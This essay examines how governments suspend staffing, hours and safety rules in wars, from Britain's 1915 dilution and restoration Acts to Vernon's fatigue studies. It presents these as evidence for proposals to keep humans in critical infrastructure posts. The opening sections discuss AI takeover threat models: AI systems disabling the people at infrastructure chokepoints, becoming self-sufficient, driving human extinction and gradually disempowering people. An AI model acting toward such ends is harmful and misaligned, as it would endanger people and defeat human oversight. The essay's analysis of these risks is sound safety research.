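# Suspension of safety and labor rules in wars and emergencies

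## What gets suspended in an emergency, and why critical posts are at issue

During wars and other emergencies, governments often suspend rules that protect workers and the public. These rules set how many qualified people must staff a plant, how many hours they may work, how much radiation they may absorb and how much the plant may pollute. A suspension is any official act, whatever its legal form, that temporarily stops such a rule from applying. The practice goes back at least to the munitions drives of the First World War, and governments used it again during the COVID-19 pandemic and the wars since 2022.

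This record bears on a question in AI safety research. Would a government at war keep in force a law that required people at the controls of power, water, transport or factories? Roughly similar rules already exist. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, requires a set number of licensed operators on shift at a power reactor. That is a staffing minimum, a rule that sets how many qualified people must be present for a plant, vehicle or hospital ward to operate. The Commission wrote it to prevent accidents. The newer idea would use similar rules to make sure that AI systems can't run the physical economy without people.

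### Why human hands matter to AI safety

AI models run on chips that need electricity, and people still build and repair most of the infrastructure that supplies both. A human chokepoint is a point in infrastructure that cannot run unless a person acts there. An AI system that killed or disabled the people at these points would soon lose its own power supply. This gives it a reason not to harm them, somewhat as nuclear deterrence gives a state a reason not to strike first.

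Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has described where this protection would end. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), she proposed as a milestone an AI population that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely with no humans alive. She told the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee that such AI systems would have to keep power plants running and repair whatever broke. To expand, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon and etch the silicon into chips. In the same conversation (Cotra and Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*), she argued that AI systems seem to need to reach this stage before they could carry out the full extinction of humanity.

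Cotra treats self-sufficiency as something to forecast. Other writers have suggested preventing it, mostly in short, informal pieces. *The benevolence of the butcher*, an essay about what becomes of people once those in power no longer need their work, lists an AI confined to thinking, with no robotics, as one possible escape. CleanTechnica's *A Better Way To Look At AI Safety* (2025) suggests banning AI in critical infrastructure, including power generation, gas lines and water treatment. A reader's comment at Understanding AI, Lee's newsletter, proposes outlawing humanoid and other dexterous robots so that machines could not fully maintain themselves. The commenter anticipated the military objection that rogue nations might build such robots anyway, and answered that the clunkier machines still allowed by law could destroy them.

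These rough proposals would protect different workers. CleanTechnica's ban would keep the operator at the control desk, while a ban on dexterous robots would keep the mechanic who replaces the pump, but software could still take over the operator's job. A serious law would have to choose which of these jobs to protect, or cover both.

There is also a slower danger that doesn't require a hostile AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call it gradual disempowerment. They argue that as AI replaces human labor and thought in the economy, culture and government, people lose influence over systems that had served them partly because those systems depended on them. On this view, requiring a human in a post preserves some of people's bargaining power as well as a way to shut the AI off.

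For now the dependence is real and does not rely on any law. Fortune (2026) reported a Goldman Sachs estimate that the US power and grid industry will need around 500,000 additional workers by 2030, in jobs that often take three to four years of training. Energy apprenticeships took in 45,000 people in 2024, but the industry needs 65,000 a year. How long the dependence will last is much less clear. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, with a median estimate of fifty years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

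Lee argues from physical constraints. Human hands have many touch sensors, today's robots wear out quickly, and the leftover jobs are scattered across the planet. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential, someone has to be there to do the 1% of the work that robots can't. Cotra suspects that robots are held back more by their brains than by their bodies, and AI companies are improving the brains fastest.

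The gap between their forecasts matters because a law requiring human operators has little effect until machines can do the work. Before then, the operators would stay in their posts even if a government suspended the law. The law starts to constrain staffing once automation works, which is also when a government at war would gain most by suspending it. Almost all of the historical cases come from before that point, so they are good evidence of how readily governments relax protective rules but weaker evidence of whether governments would replace the people those rules protect.

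The proposal also has gaps that better drafting wouldn't close. A company can copy a trained model as many times as its hardware allows, and If Anyone Builds It's *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization* argues that AI can therefore achieve in minutes the population growth that takes humans hundreds of years. Only physical constraints could slow such a population down. Even there, Cotra sees a second route to self-sufficiency that a rule about who staffs a control room would not cover, in which very capable systems direct laboratory work towards small, self-replicating, partly biological machines.

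### The legal forms of suspension

A legislature can suspend a rule by statute. Britain's Munitions of War Act 1915 suspended workshop rules and customs that restricted output in the factories under its control. An emergency order is quicker because a minister, president or department issues it under powers the legislature has already granted. In March 2011 Japan's health ministry used such an order to raise the radiation limit for emergency workers at the Fukushima nuclear plant from 100 to 250 millisieverts. Some emergency powers do not suspend safety rules. The US Defense Production Act, for instance, lets the president move government orders to the front of a supplier's queue.

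A waiver or an exemption is narrower, because it excuses only a named person, firm or class from a rule that stays in force. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, distinguishes the two in a 2017 recommendation. *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* uses "waiver" when Congress has expressly authorized an agency to excuse someone from a requirement, and "exemption" when that authority is only implicit. ACUS acknowledges that agencies use the terms in various ways.

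The pandemic provided an example of each. In 2020 the US health department used a waiver power in the Social Security Act to let hospitals employ nurse anesthetists without a physician's supervision, where state law allowed it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission used an exemption clause in its own regulations to grant relief from its limits on working hours to individual plants that applied. Agencies often require a compensating measure, a substitute safeguard such as extra rest breaks.

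In the last form, the rule stays in place but an agency decides not to enforce it. In March 2020 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that it did not expect to seek penalties for missed routine monitoring and reporting where it agreed that the pandemic was the cause. Such decisions are hard to challenge in court. *Waivers, Exemptions, and Prosecutorial Discretion* (Nielson, 2017) cites the Supreme Court's ruling in Heckler v. Chaney (1985), under which courts generally do not review a choice not to enforce. Judges leave it to the agency to weigh where its resources would do the most good and whether it is likely to win.

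This creates a gap in a law on required posts. A government under pressure could keep the law formally in force while the regulator lets plants know that inspectors will not fine them for an unfilled post.

### What a suspension does to the people at the post

The legal form of a suspension indicates little about its effects in the plant. There are five possible effects, and a single order can have several at once.

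- People leave the post. A regulator might allow a pumping station to run unattended overnight although the rule demands an operator.
- Less qualified people fill it. British war industry called this dilution: employers gave parts of skilled workers' jobs to less skilled workers.
- The same people work longer or take more exposure. Emergency crews at Fukushima did so under the higher radiation limit, and US truckers carrying relief supplies in 2020 could drive past the usual limits on hours.
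- The government compels people to stay. From 1941 Britain's Essential Work Orders barred workers in listed firms from quitting without an official's permission. An essential worker, more generally, is anyone whom an official order or list treats as needed on the job during an emergency.
- Limits on the plant itself go. A section 202(c) order, by which the US Department of Energy tells a power plant or grid operator to run or connect equipment, can keep a plant generating above its normal pollution limits.

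The human chokepoint disappears only when the people are removed. A plant run by half-trained recruits, exhausted staff or conscripts would still stop if everyone on site walked out, and so would one with its pollution limits lifted. Compulsion is good evidence that the chokepoint exists, since a government has little reason to forbid people to leave posts that it could do without.

Headcount alone can be a misleading measure. If a suspension cuts a control room from five operators to three, the plant is probably less safe, but it still can't run without people. The chokepoint disappears when the last operator becomes optional, which can happen on paper well before any operators leave the control room.

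The other effects can still defeat the chokepoint's purpose. A person at a critical post is a check on a machine only if that person can tell when something is wrong and can refuse to cooperate. Dilution makes workers less able to spot problems, and compulsion makes it harder for them to refuse. Cotra and Lee discuss an extreme version in which people wearing head cameras and earpieces do unskilled physical work while an AI tells them exactly what to do. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can cost-effectively do everything people do, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. An order that forbade quitting might force them to. The AI would still depend on human labor and a staffing inspector would find every post filled, but the workers could do little to check the AI.

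Recent engineering work on AI in infrastructure makes a similar point. *SoK* (2026), on the security of AI in critical infrastructure, holds that operators must design, exercise and maintain human control, and cannot infer it from "nominal override authority". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that an organization can have the legal right and physical access to switch a system off, yet find it very hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. It says independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested transition procedures can make an interruption less disruptive. A law that required only a person's presence would therefore meet the walkout test when it passed, but could still fail to achieve its purpose.

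### Whether suspended rules come back

It matters whether a suspension is temporary or permanent. The pessimistic view, that suspensions may outlast the emergency, draws on the work of Robert Higgs, an American economic historian. His book *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) argues that the US federal government grew in the twentieth century mainly through the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War. According to Econlib's summary, the government lost much of its added power after each crisis but never shrank back to its earlier level. Higgs called this a ratchet effect. By conventional measures, according to the Independent Institute, the government was three to six times as large in the 1980s as in 1900.

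The Mercatus Center's *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* argues that the cause is opportunists inside and outside government, who pursue their own objectives in each phase of an emergency. If that is right, a suspension that saves a firm money will have defenders long after the emergency ends.

Higgs was writing about powers that governments gain, though, and a government that suspends a safety rule usually regulates less. Compulsory work fits his thesis directly, but a relaxed limit on hours fits only if the thesis is read loosely, as a claim that any emergency measure leaves lasting change. Read strictly, the thesis could even support the case for required posts, because Higgs counted new regulatory power among the lasting effects of crises.

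The opposing view is that courts, expiry dates and interest groups restore suspended rules. Courts sometimes stop a government during a war. In 1952, while US troops were fighting in Korea, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills. An expiry date ends a suspension unless someone renews it, so those who want it to continue have to act. The Environmental Protection Agency set one for its pandemic policy and let the policy end on 31 August 2020. Interest groups matter because some of those who lose from a suspension have an organization, members and votes.

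Courts can do little about a decision not to enforce a rule, officials can keep renewing an expiry date, and a union can't press for a rule's return without members. The last problem arises only when people are removed. Overworked operators are still there after the war to demand their old hours back, but operators who lost their posts may have found other work and let their skills lapse. A rule is therefore restored only when it returns in practice as well as in law. The British craft unions of 1915 are a favorable case for the optimists because they had a written promise that the old rules would return and enough members to insist on it.

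## Britain's relaxed craft rules and the promise to restore them, 1915–1950

The rules those unions gave up were workshop customs, not Acts of Parliament. Skilled engineers and shipbuilders had won them from employers over generations. According to Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates, the Minister of Labour, Sir Robert Horne, told the House of Commons in 1919 that the rules covered overtime, night duty and Sunday work, the processes each worker could do, the class of labor allowed on each machine, the output expected from it, and the boundaries between trades. They also kept women and boys off much of the work. *Law as a Bargaining Weapon* (Rubin 1989) adds rules on apprenticeship and on how many people worked a machine.

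Most of these rules protected jobs and pay rather than safety, although the limits on hours also affected fatigue, which government researchers soon began to study. J. R. Clynes, a Labour MP who had represented his union in the 1915 talks, told the Commons that men who worked harder had generally found their pay rates cut, and had organized to defend themselves. Still, a custom that only a craftsman who has completed an apprenticeship may run a certain machine resembles a law that only a qualified person may fill a certain post.

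### One job before and after dilution

Turning an artillery shell meant cutting a rough steel forging to an exact diameter on a lathe, a machine that spins the metal against a cutting tool. By craft custom this was work for a turner, a man who had served an apprenticeship. He read the drawing, chose and ground the tool, set up the machine, made the cut and measured the result.

Under dilution, managers split the job of machining a shell among several lathes. One made only the first rough cut, another bored out the inside, and a third cut the groove for the copper band that grips the gun barrel. Stops on each machine fixed how far the tool could travel. A woman with brief training could clamp the shell in place, start the cut and check the diameter with a gauge that either fitted or didn't. A skilled man, the tool setter, kept several of these machines adjusted and dealt with any problems.

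Every lathe still needed an operator, and a walkout by a few tool setters could still stop a shop. But most machine workers now knew one operation and little about the rest.

### From agreement to compulsion

Britain was short of skilled workers partly because it had let them enlist. By July 1915 a fifth of its engineers had joined up, according to the historian Chris Wrigley in 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War. In the autumn of 1914 employers and unions had failed to agree on how to produce more with fewer skilled men, and the government intervened.

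On 17 March 1915 David Lloyd George, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, opened a three-day conference with union leaders at the Treasury. Under the resulting Treasury Agreement, the unions would relax their practices and take disputes to arbitration instead of striking. In return, the government would require every munitions contractor to promise that any departure from pre-war practice "shall only be for the period of the War".

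Not every union signed. The miners walked out on the first day, according to *wartime revolution in trade union conditions*, part of a history by the Trades Union Congress, the national federation of unions. The Amalgamated Society of Engineers, a craft union that stood to lose a great deal from dilution, held out for separate assurances that the practices would be suspended only in firms doing war work and that those firms' excess profits would be limited.

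By June 1915, Wrigley reports, engineering had 48,000 fewer workers than before the war, and munitions factories were about 14,000 short of what they needed. The Munitions of War Act, passed on 2 July, made the voluntary agreement legally binding and banned strikes and lockouts. It also created "controlled establishments", munitions firms where the state limited profits and special courts, called munitions tribunals, enforced factory discipline. A worker who wanted to quit priority work needed a leaving certificate stating that the employer no longer required him. The act therefore let less qualified people into skilled jobs while making it harder for skilled workers to leave them. Britain combined these measures again when it directed labor after 1939.

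One clause required employers to record every practice they departed from, so that there would be a list of what to restore after the war.

The government had less control over its workers than the Act suggests. In the first three months of 1916 the 21 busiest local tribunals heard 5,828 cases, many for bad timekeeping or leaving without a certificate. But in their first year the tribunals convicted only 1,006 people of striking and collected £1,365 in fines, less than £1 10s. each. When miners in South Wales struck in July 1915 despite the ban on strikes, Lloyd George conceded most of their demands, because the country couldn't do without coal and nobody could replace the miners.

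Engineers resisted too, above all on the Clyde, the shipbuilding and engineering district around Glasgow. Many skilled men there objected to dilution, the use of unskilled workers of either sex for skilled work. Wrigley describes strikes that joined conservative craftsmen, who wanted to protect the trade, with socialist ones, who complained that state controls on labor were making private owners rich. Communist writers later remembered the unrest on the Clyde as a near-revolution. Alastair Reid, who studied shipbuilding, argued that historians had exaggerated the importance of dilution and that there was evidence of real contention over it only on the Clyde. Wrigley takes a middle position, saying that few historians now believe there was a revolutionary crisis, but that Sheffield and Coventry also had militant shop stewards and the government was determined to deal firmly with dissent that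 affected war production.

Dilution went ahead despite the resistance. Between July 1914 and July 1918, the number of women in engineering, excluding the ordnance works, rose by 670%. The number of men also rose, by 23%, so women were doing more than replacing men who had gone to the front. The industry was growing much faster than apprenticeships could supply it with workers. By 1919 the government had records of between 30,000 and 40,000 departures from pre-war custom, and Horne thought the list was far from complete. He attributed three quarters of them to women working machines that only men had worked before and to similar changes, such as boys doing men's jobs or piece rates replacing time rates.

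### The Act of 1919

After the Armistice, Lloyd George, by then Prime Minister, repeated the pledge to employers and unions at Caxton Hall in London. A joint committee of the two sides began work that November, as Hansard (1919) records, and by February the government had a bill on the way. Wikiwand's *Restoration of Pre-War Practices Act 1919* dates the main Commons debate to 2 June and royal assent to 15 August, nine months after the fighting stopped.

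During the debate, one MP asked why the government needed a statute to restore customs that had never rested on one. Horne answered that the government had given its word and had no other way to compel employers to keep it. Clynes said more bluntly that the unions did not trust the employers.

As Horne described the bill, every employer covered would have two months to restore the practices dropped for war purposes and would then have to keep them for a year. Firms founded during the war would have to adopt the customs of comparable older ones. The munitions tribunals would remain in place to fine employers £25 for each day they failed to comply. Anyone who wanted to prosecute would have to give the employer a week's notice and name the practice.

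Ministers and MPs supported the bill but hoped it would see little use. Horne assured the House that it would not mean a return to customs that had held back output, since Britain now had war debts to pay and export markets to win back. James Seddon, who had been party to the 1915 agreement, hoped the measure would soon be "a dead letter".

Restoring the old rules also disadvantaged some workers. Major Edward Wood told the Commons that 792,000 women were working in the affected trades in July 1918, of whom only 450,000 were directly replacing men. By his figures, the old rules might shut out some 340,000 women who had not directly replaced men. Horne replied that the bill excluded no woman from a position she had held before the war and bound employers for only twelve months. Clynes, who commended the bill, added that less skilled men also had a right to advance and that craftsmen could not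 go on ignoring that right.

### A weapon for bargaining

Unions rarely took employers to court under the Act. A history of Clydeside industry that Rubin cites counted 25 complaints. In one test case, an official of the engineers' union in Yorkshire brought a case against Smith, Barker & Willson. The appeal judge sent it back to the local tribunal, which fined the firm £50, the maximum penalty for two days. In another case, the woodcutting machinists' union accused a Glasgow packing-box maker of keeping women on after the war. That dispute ended in the employer's favor in February 1921.

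The courts' readings of the Act disappointed even some of the people who administered it. After a Scottish appeal judgment went against the union side, Sir David Shackleton, permanent secretary of the Ministry of Labour, conceded that the unions had some cause for complaint. He wrote that the decision "certainly is not in harmony with the promises" that had secured the relaxation of craft rules. A union official told the tribunal that his members couldn't follow the legal subtleties and that it looked to him as if the pledge was being broken.

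The Act was more useful as a threat than as a way to win cases. The compulsory week's notice gave an employer time to settle before risking a daily fine. A union could insist on an old custom or offer to give it up in exchange for something it wanted more. The idea of such an exchange predated the Act. In May 1917 the *Glasgow Herald* quoted a speaker who loathed the pre-war conditions and wanted to "barter them for better conditions". Employers tried the same tactic after the Armistice, when they asked for their own lapsed practices to be restored. The unions asked when anyone had promised them that.

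It is harder to say how far the old practices came back. The labor historian G. D. H. Cole, whom Rubin cites, believed that the unions' wartime campaigning had persuaded employers that allowing the practices was the easiest course. The historian of Weir's, a Glasgow engineering firm, claimed that employers in the west of Scotland gave up new mass-production lines rather than fight the skilled men, but Rubin points out that this conflicts with Cole's account. Some customs certainly lasted. In 1926 a joint report by shipbuilding employers and unions listed many practices to which the employers objected, including rules about which trade could bore a hole. An MP with knowledge of the industry said in 1950 that some were still in force.

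Elsewhere, unions and employers fought over the return of the old rules. The MP Charles Gibson, a trade unionist for forty years, recalled in 1950 that employers in 1918 and 1919 would not discuss restoring them, and said this was why he had been in so many strikes. Rubin traces the background of the 1922 national engineering lockout to these disputes. Parliament repealed the Act in 1927, long after the year of compulsory restoration had ended.

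### The second promise

Parliament made the promise again in the Second World War with the Restoration of Pre-War Trade Practices Act 1942, which received royal assent on 26 February that year, according to Hansard. Its terms were more generous on paper. Employers would have two months after the end of the "war period" to restore the old practices, and would then have to keep them for 18 months rather than the previous 12. An employer and a union could also agree in writing to waive or change any of the practices.

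The promise's weak point was that the war period ended only when the Minister of Labour named a day. In December 1946 the minister, George Isaacs, announced that he would name one in December 1947, and described the announcement as "honouring that pledge" (Hansard, 1946). He never named one. In a Hansard exchange on trade practices, he told MPs that his advisory council of employers and unions wanted another twelve months, to avoid disturbing production. The government agreed and kept postponing the date each year with the consent of both sides.

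Because of the delays, the war period was still legally running, so any custom that a firm dropped in 1948 or 1949 also counted as a wartime departure that the firm would one day have to reverse. Employers' duties kept growing, though nobody enforced them. A second Act, the Restoration of Pre-War Trade Practices Act 1950, limited the duty to customs dropped up to 15 August 1945. It also abolished the deadline for naming the day, so the government could put off ordering restoration indefinitely.

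Hardly anyone in Parliament claimed that the order would come. Isaacs told the Commons that he saw "absolutely no desire or intention on either side" to go back (Hansard, 1950). An opposition MP spoke of putting the practices into cold storage and hoped they would stay there until they passed into oblivion. In the House of Lords, Lord Altrincham said the bill's title was misleading because its real purpose was "to validate the non-restoration" of the old practices (Hansard, 1950).

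He was right. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Statute Law Revision Twelfth Report* (1985) found that no government had ever made the order, and that the legislation of 1942 and 1950 therefore "never became operative". The commissions, which advise on law reform, consulted the employers' and union federations and knew of no objection to repeal. The *Statute Law (Repeals) Act 1986* repealed both Acts, 44 years after the promise.

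### Kept or empty?

There is a good case that the government kept its promise from the first war. Within a year of the Armistice it passed an enforceable law on terms that organized employers accepted, and the TUC's own history says this was "in accordance with the wartime agreement". The small number of complaints doesn't show that the Act failed, since a custom that an employer restored without dispute would never have reached a tribunal. A better reason for doubt is that the Act gave unions a legal right to their customs for one year, after they had given them up for more than three.

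The other reading is that the old rules no longer fitted the work. Gibson remembered that after 1918 processes had changed so fast that people struggled to see how a modern one was related to its pre-war version. A rule reserving shell turning for turners is hard to apply once the job has become several operations on several machines. Where a firm had also moved from time rates to piece rates, restoring the old custom meant reversing the pay system as well as the staffing.

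This reading fits the second war better than the first, but new machines weren't the only reason the unions let the promise lapse. Gibson credited full employment, because craftsmen had less need of rules that shared out scarce work when jobs were plentiful. Isaacs mentioned, almost in passing, that the diluted workers were still in their jobs in 1950 and that the unions had taken them in as members. A union that demanded restoration would therefore have been asking employers to remove some of its own members. The unions kept the legal right to restoration in case unemployment returned, but never used it.

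So Parliament did not exactly break the second promise, because the organizations it had made the promise to chose not to insist on it. That was reasonable for rules that existed mainly to protect their members. But a law on required posts would be meant to protect everyone who depends on the plant. If it copied the 1942 waiver clause, an employer and a union could give up that protection in return for higher pay or generous severance, without asking anyone else.

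## Long hours and output in munitions factories, 1915–1942

The customs that craft unions gave up in 1915 included limits on overtime. Custom and agreements with employers limited men's hours. For women and anyone under 18, the Factory Acts also limited the normal working week to 60 hours, and an international convention barred women from night work. The government relaxed these legal limits too. Because fuses and shells are easy to count, researchers could measure what the extra hours produced.

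Most of the relaxation of working-hours rules came through the Home Office, the ministry in charge of factory inspection. It granted exemptions to firms that applied, and a general order for munitions factories let women and young people work up to 67½ hours a week. By November 1915 about 80 orders also allowed Sunday work, some of them for boys only. According to *Hours, Fatigue, and Health in British Munition Factories* (1917), a US Bureau of Labor Statistics reprint of British reports, firms tended to ask for longer hours than they ordinarily needed, to have some latitude in an emergency.

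Men worked the longest hours, commonly 70 to 90 a week and in a few cases more than 100, according to *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2014) by the economist John Pencavel. A long day ran from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m., and in some factories people changing from the day shift to the night shift worked 18 hours without going home. The extra hours fell most heavily on the workers who were hardest to replace. Tool setters and gauge makers had some of the longest weeks because they were the hardest to find, and foremen, unlike ordinary workers, couldn't take days off.

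In September 1915 Lloyd George, the Minister of Munitions, appointed the Health of Munition Workers Committee to advise on fatigue, hours and health. Sir George Newman, a doctor, chaired it, and its members included factory inspectors, medical researchers and the Labour MP J. R. Clynes. The Committee wanted to know which hours would yield the most munitions over months or years. It did not object in principle to any number of hours, as long as workers stayed healthy and efficient.

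Employers gave the Committee contradictory answers. Many said that seven days' work produced only six days' output. One firm had cut the official week in a heavy machine shop from 78½ hours to 65½, and found that the men actually worked slightly more hours because they missed less time. Other firms, some of them very large, ran 15-hour days and were just as sure that shorter days would reduce output. In January 1916 the Committee recommended at most 65 to 67 hours a week for men and 60 for women. It had few figures to support those limits, so it sent investigators into the factories to collect some.

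### Vernon's counts

The most important of these investigators was H. M. Vernon, an Oxford physiologist who had spent a vacation in 1915 working in a Birmingham shell factory. He used the factories' wage records. Most workers earned piece rates, so clerks had already recorded how much each one made, and the workers did not know that a researcher would study the figures.

His largest group was about 100 women who turned aluminum fuse bodies, the casings of the devices that set off shells. Each woman stood at a lathe all day and made seven cuts on every piece. In the six weeks before Christmas 1915, the women worked an average of 68.2 hours a week, not counting lost time. The factory then shortened the week, and over eight weeks in the spring they averaged 59.7 hours. Their hourly output rose by 23%, so their weekly output rose by 8% despite the shorter hours.

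Vernon went on studying this job for 93 weeks. Vernon (1921) later reported in *Industrial Fatigue and Efficiency* that an earlier cut from 66 hours of actual work a week to about 54 had left weekly output unchanged. When the factory also stopped Sunday work, the women averaged 47.5 hours and made 13% more than they had at 66.

Part of the gain came from workers wasting less time on shorter shifts. Vernon read the electricity meters every two minutes to see how quickly the women started their lathes and how early they stopped. In spring 1916 they lost 37 minutes a shift to slow starts and early stops, but by the following January only 26.5. Women on 12-hour shifts took about 90 minutes of unscheduled rest, compared with 65 minutes on 10-hour shifts. Vernon thought that experienced workers unconsciously settled into a pace they could sustain, so some of the extra time in a longer shift went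 to rest.

The women were slow to adjust their pace, though. After the first cut in hours, their hourly output did not improve for four weeks, and it took 14 weeks to level off. By contrast, when 23 men boring shrapnel shells went from about 48 hours of work a week to 60, their hourly output barely fell for three weeks, so their weekly output rose by a quarter. Shortages of material then made the figures unreliable. A minister who looked only at the first month would have concluded that lengthening hours raised output and that shortening them did not.

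The figures on absence are harder to interpret. The fuse turners lost 6.6 hours a week through bad timekeeping before Christmas and 4.6 hours in the spring. But the share of weeks in which a woman worked less than 45 hours, which Vernon took as a sign of sickness, rose from 4% to 12% despite the shorter schedule. Vernon blamed the strain of lathe work, since women in sedentary jobs had far fewer such weeks. Comparing different jobs can't separate the effect of hours from the effect of the work, however. Better evidence comes from a government ordnance factory, where men lost 7% of their time to sickness on a 63½-hour week and 4% on a 54-hour week.

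Vernon also studied about 50,000 accidents at four factories with more than 15,000 workers. *Why Accidents Occur* (1918), a summary in New Zealand's *Press* newspaper, reported that he found fatigue an important factor in accidents among women on 12-hour days but thought it had little to do with men's accidents. Speed mattered more, since working 10% faster could raise accidents by 50% or even 100% because people put their hands near the cutting tools more often. This complicates the case for shorter hours, because rested workers also worked faster. Higher output per hour in the fuse shops therefore does not prove that the shops became safer.

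### Why some jobs gained and others lost

Shorter hours did not raise output everywhere. By 1921 Vernon had long records for four jobs in fuse making and could compare them by how much the worker controlled the pace.

| Job | Worker's control over the pace | Actual weekly hours, before and after | Change in weekly output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men cutting screw threads by hand | Complete | 58.2 to 50.4 | +19% |
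| Women turning fuse bodies | Partial | 66.0 to 47.5 | +13% |
| Women milling screw threads | Only a fifth of the time | 64.9 to 48.1 | −1% |
| Youths boring caps | None | 70.6 to 54.5 | −7% |

The youths in the last row tended semi-automatic machines. About four times a minute they took out one cap and clamped in another, which took less than two seconds in all, and then they waited. They still raised their hourly output by about a fifth, apparently by working more steadily, but this did not make up for 16 fewer hours. In 1916 Vernon had estimated that maximum output on this job would require 70 or more hours a week.

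So the output argument for limiting hours was strong where a person's effort set the pace, but weak where a machine did. A factory could benefit from protecting its hand workers. This is a problem for a law on required posts, because automation makes more jobs machine-paced. The output argument also gives no reason to keep a person in a job that a machine could do alone, since the machine doesn't tire.

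### Pencavel's estimates

Vernon mostly compared averages before and after a change. Pencavel (discussion paper 2014, published version 2015) went back to the weekly records and estimated how output varied across the whole range of hours. He had 122 weekly observations, mainly from 1916, on four groups: about 100 women turning fuse bodies, 40 women milling screw threads, 56 men cutting threads by hand and 15 youths boring caps. The hours they actually worked ranged from 24 to 72.5 a week.

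Below 49 hours a week, output was proportional to hours. Above 49, each extra hour added less than the one before, and output peaked at about 63 hours. Pencavel had relatively few observations beyond that peak, so he concluded more cautiously that output hardly responded to hours above 60. The 49-hour threshold is also approximate. He chose it because many countries adopted a 48-hour week soon after the war, and because it fitted the records better than the other values he tried.

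His equation makes it possible to compare two long schedules. For a week of H hours, where H is above 49, the output beyond that of a 49-hour week is

126.1 × (H − 49) − 4.533 × (H − 49)²

in index units, with a typical 56-hour week worth roughly 6,900. The first part is what the extra hours would yield if the workers kept up their earlier pace. The second is what they lose by slowing down.

- At 56 hours, the 7 extra hours add 883 units and slowing down takes away 222, for a gain of 661.
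- At 70 hours, the 21 extra hours add 2,648 units and slowing down takes away 1,999, for a gain of 649.

Workers produce 12 fewer units in a 70-hour week than in a 56-hour week, a difference of under 0.2%. The extra 14 hours add no output, but the factory still has to pay for light and heat during them.

Sunday work explains some of this. Comparing weeks of the same length, Pencavel found that output was about 10% lower when people had worked on Sunday. Once he allowed for that, output peaked at 68 hours a week instead of 63. On these estimates, 56 hours over six days would produce about 4% more than 70 hours over seven, but 70 hours over six days would produce about 8% more than 56. Much of the lost output seems to have come from losing the day of rest, which suggests that a government extending hours in an emergency should lengthen the other working days before it takes away the rest day.

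Pencavel also says that 48 hours over six days would slightly outproduce 70 hours over seven, but the coefficients printed in the discussion paper put the seven-day week's output about 10% higher. His evidence suggests that cutting a 70-hour week to the mid-50s would not have reduced output, but cutting it to 48 probably would have, at least for the four jobs taken together.

### Other explanations

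Pencavel's figures come from Vernon's records, so they can't confirm Vernon's results independently. If something other than fatigue caused the changes in output, it would bias both analyses.

Practice probably does not explain the women's higher output. Vernon compared fuse turners who had started about five months before his study with others who had an average of six weeks' experience. The two groups' hourly output differed by only 1%, both before Christmas and in the spring. He also reported that the tools, machines and alloy had not changed.

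A comparison from an earlier summer is more convincing. It was very small but close to an experiment. For five weeks, 17 of the women worked between 52 and 63 hours a week while 14 others kept to the usual long week. Over the last three weeks, the first group made 18% more per hour. When both groups later worked the same long hours, their output was identical, so the 17 had not been better workers to begin with.

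The 13% gain over nearly two years is weaker evidence than the 8% gain over a few months. Vernon admitted that he had made no allowance for improvement that might have happened anyway, though he thought it would be slight. Yet the fuse turners' hourly output rose by about 15% while their official week was still 74½ hours. He attributed this to worse timekeeping, which gave them more rest. He may be right, but gradual improvement in how the shop ran could have produced a similar rise.

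Vernon set aside some weeks when material ran short, but shortages and holidays still account for some of the short weeks in Pencavel's data. Output in a week cut short by a lack of metal is a poor guide to what people would produce in a planned short week.

Piece rates gave workers a reason to speed up when their hours fell, because otherwise they would have lost pay. The Munitions of War Act had also banned limits on output. Workers on a fixed wage might have sped up less. The records also cover only the workers who lasted, whom Vernon described as the fittest. He wrote in 1940 that about a third of the women in the First World War had dropped out every three months through ill health. An average workforce would presumably have tired sooner than the workers he studied.

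The pattern doesn't hold in the figures that Ethel Osborne, another investigator, recorded for 43 women who cut the ends off rough shell forgings, some weighing about 140 pounds. The women worked between 25 and 63 hours a week, and Pencavel found their output roughly proportional to hours across that range. More than half worked 45 hours or less, so there were few long weeks in which a slowdown could appear. Pencavel concluded that the point at which output flattens depends on the worker and the job.

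### Watching is different from making

None of these people had a job like that of a control-room operator, who is there to notice when something goes wrong and may produce nothing countable for most of a shift. The nearest case in Vernon's book is the driver of an overhead crane, who sat in a cabin all day, ready to move a load as soon as it was needed. Vernon expected such a man to suffer mostly from mental fatigue and to have plenty of energy left for his garden in the evening. He doubted that any single test of fatigue could suit every occupation.

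Counting output alone can miss a decline in quality. Vernon cites a study of four typesetters whose output fell by about a sixth between their second and fourth hours of work in the morning, while their errors nearly tripled. He also quotes a Dr. Rivers, who pointed out that people doing mental work can get worse at it without feeling tired.

A power station could therefore run its operators on 12-hour shifts for weeks and generate as much electricity as ever. The loss would appear only when a fault developed and a tired operator missed it. Regulators limit reactor staff's hours for this reason, even though production figures show no need for it. Fatigue matters more for people who serve as a check on an automated system than Vernon's output figures would suggest.

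### Learning it twice

Britain began to restore limits on hours during the war. In September 1916 the Home Office issued a new general order adopting the Committee's recommendations, and in its final report of April 1918 the Committee said that even the hours allowed by that order were now too long. The craft unions did not get their customs back until peacetime, but limits on hours returned earlier because the government had evidence that exceeding them did not produce more shells.

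The United States took up the British findings almost at once. On 7 April 1917, the day after Congress declared war, the Council of National Defense asked the Department of Labor to reprint the British reports, and the first volumes appeared that month. The fourth, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Industrial Efficiency and Fatigue in British Munition Factories* (1917), appeared in July and covered the Committee's work on night shifts and lost time. It advised rotating people between days and nights because permanent night workers produced less. *Women as Munition Makers* (Hewes and Walter 1917), published by the Russell Sage Foundation, summarized the British material alongside a study of munitions workers in Connecticut. In November the Army's Ordnance Department advised its arsenals and contractors to limit an adult's working day to ten hours. Many legal limits on hours were state laws,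 which came under pressure in the next war.

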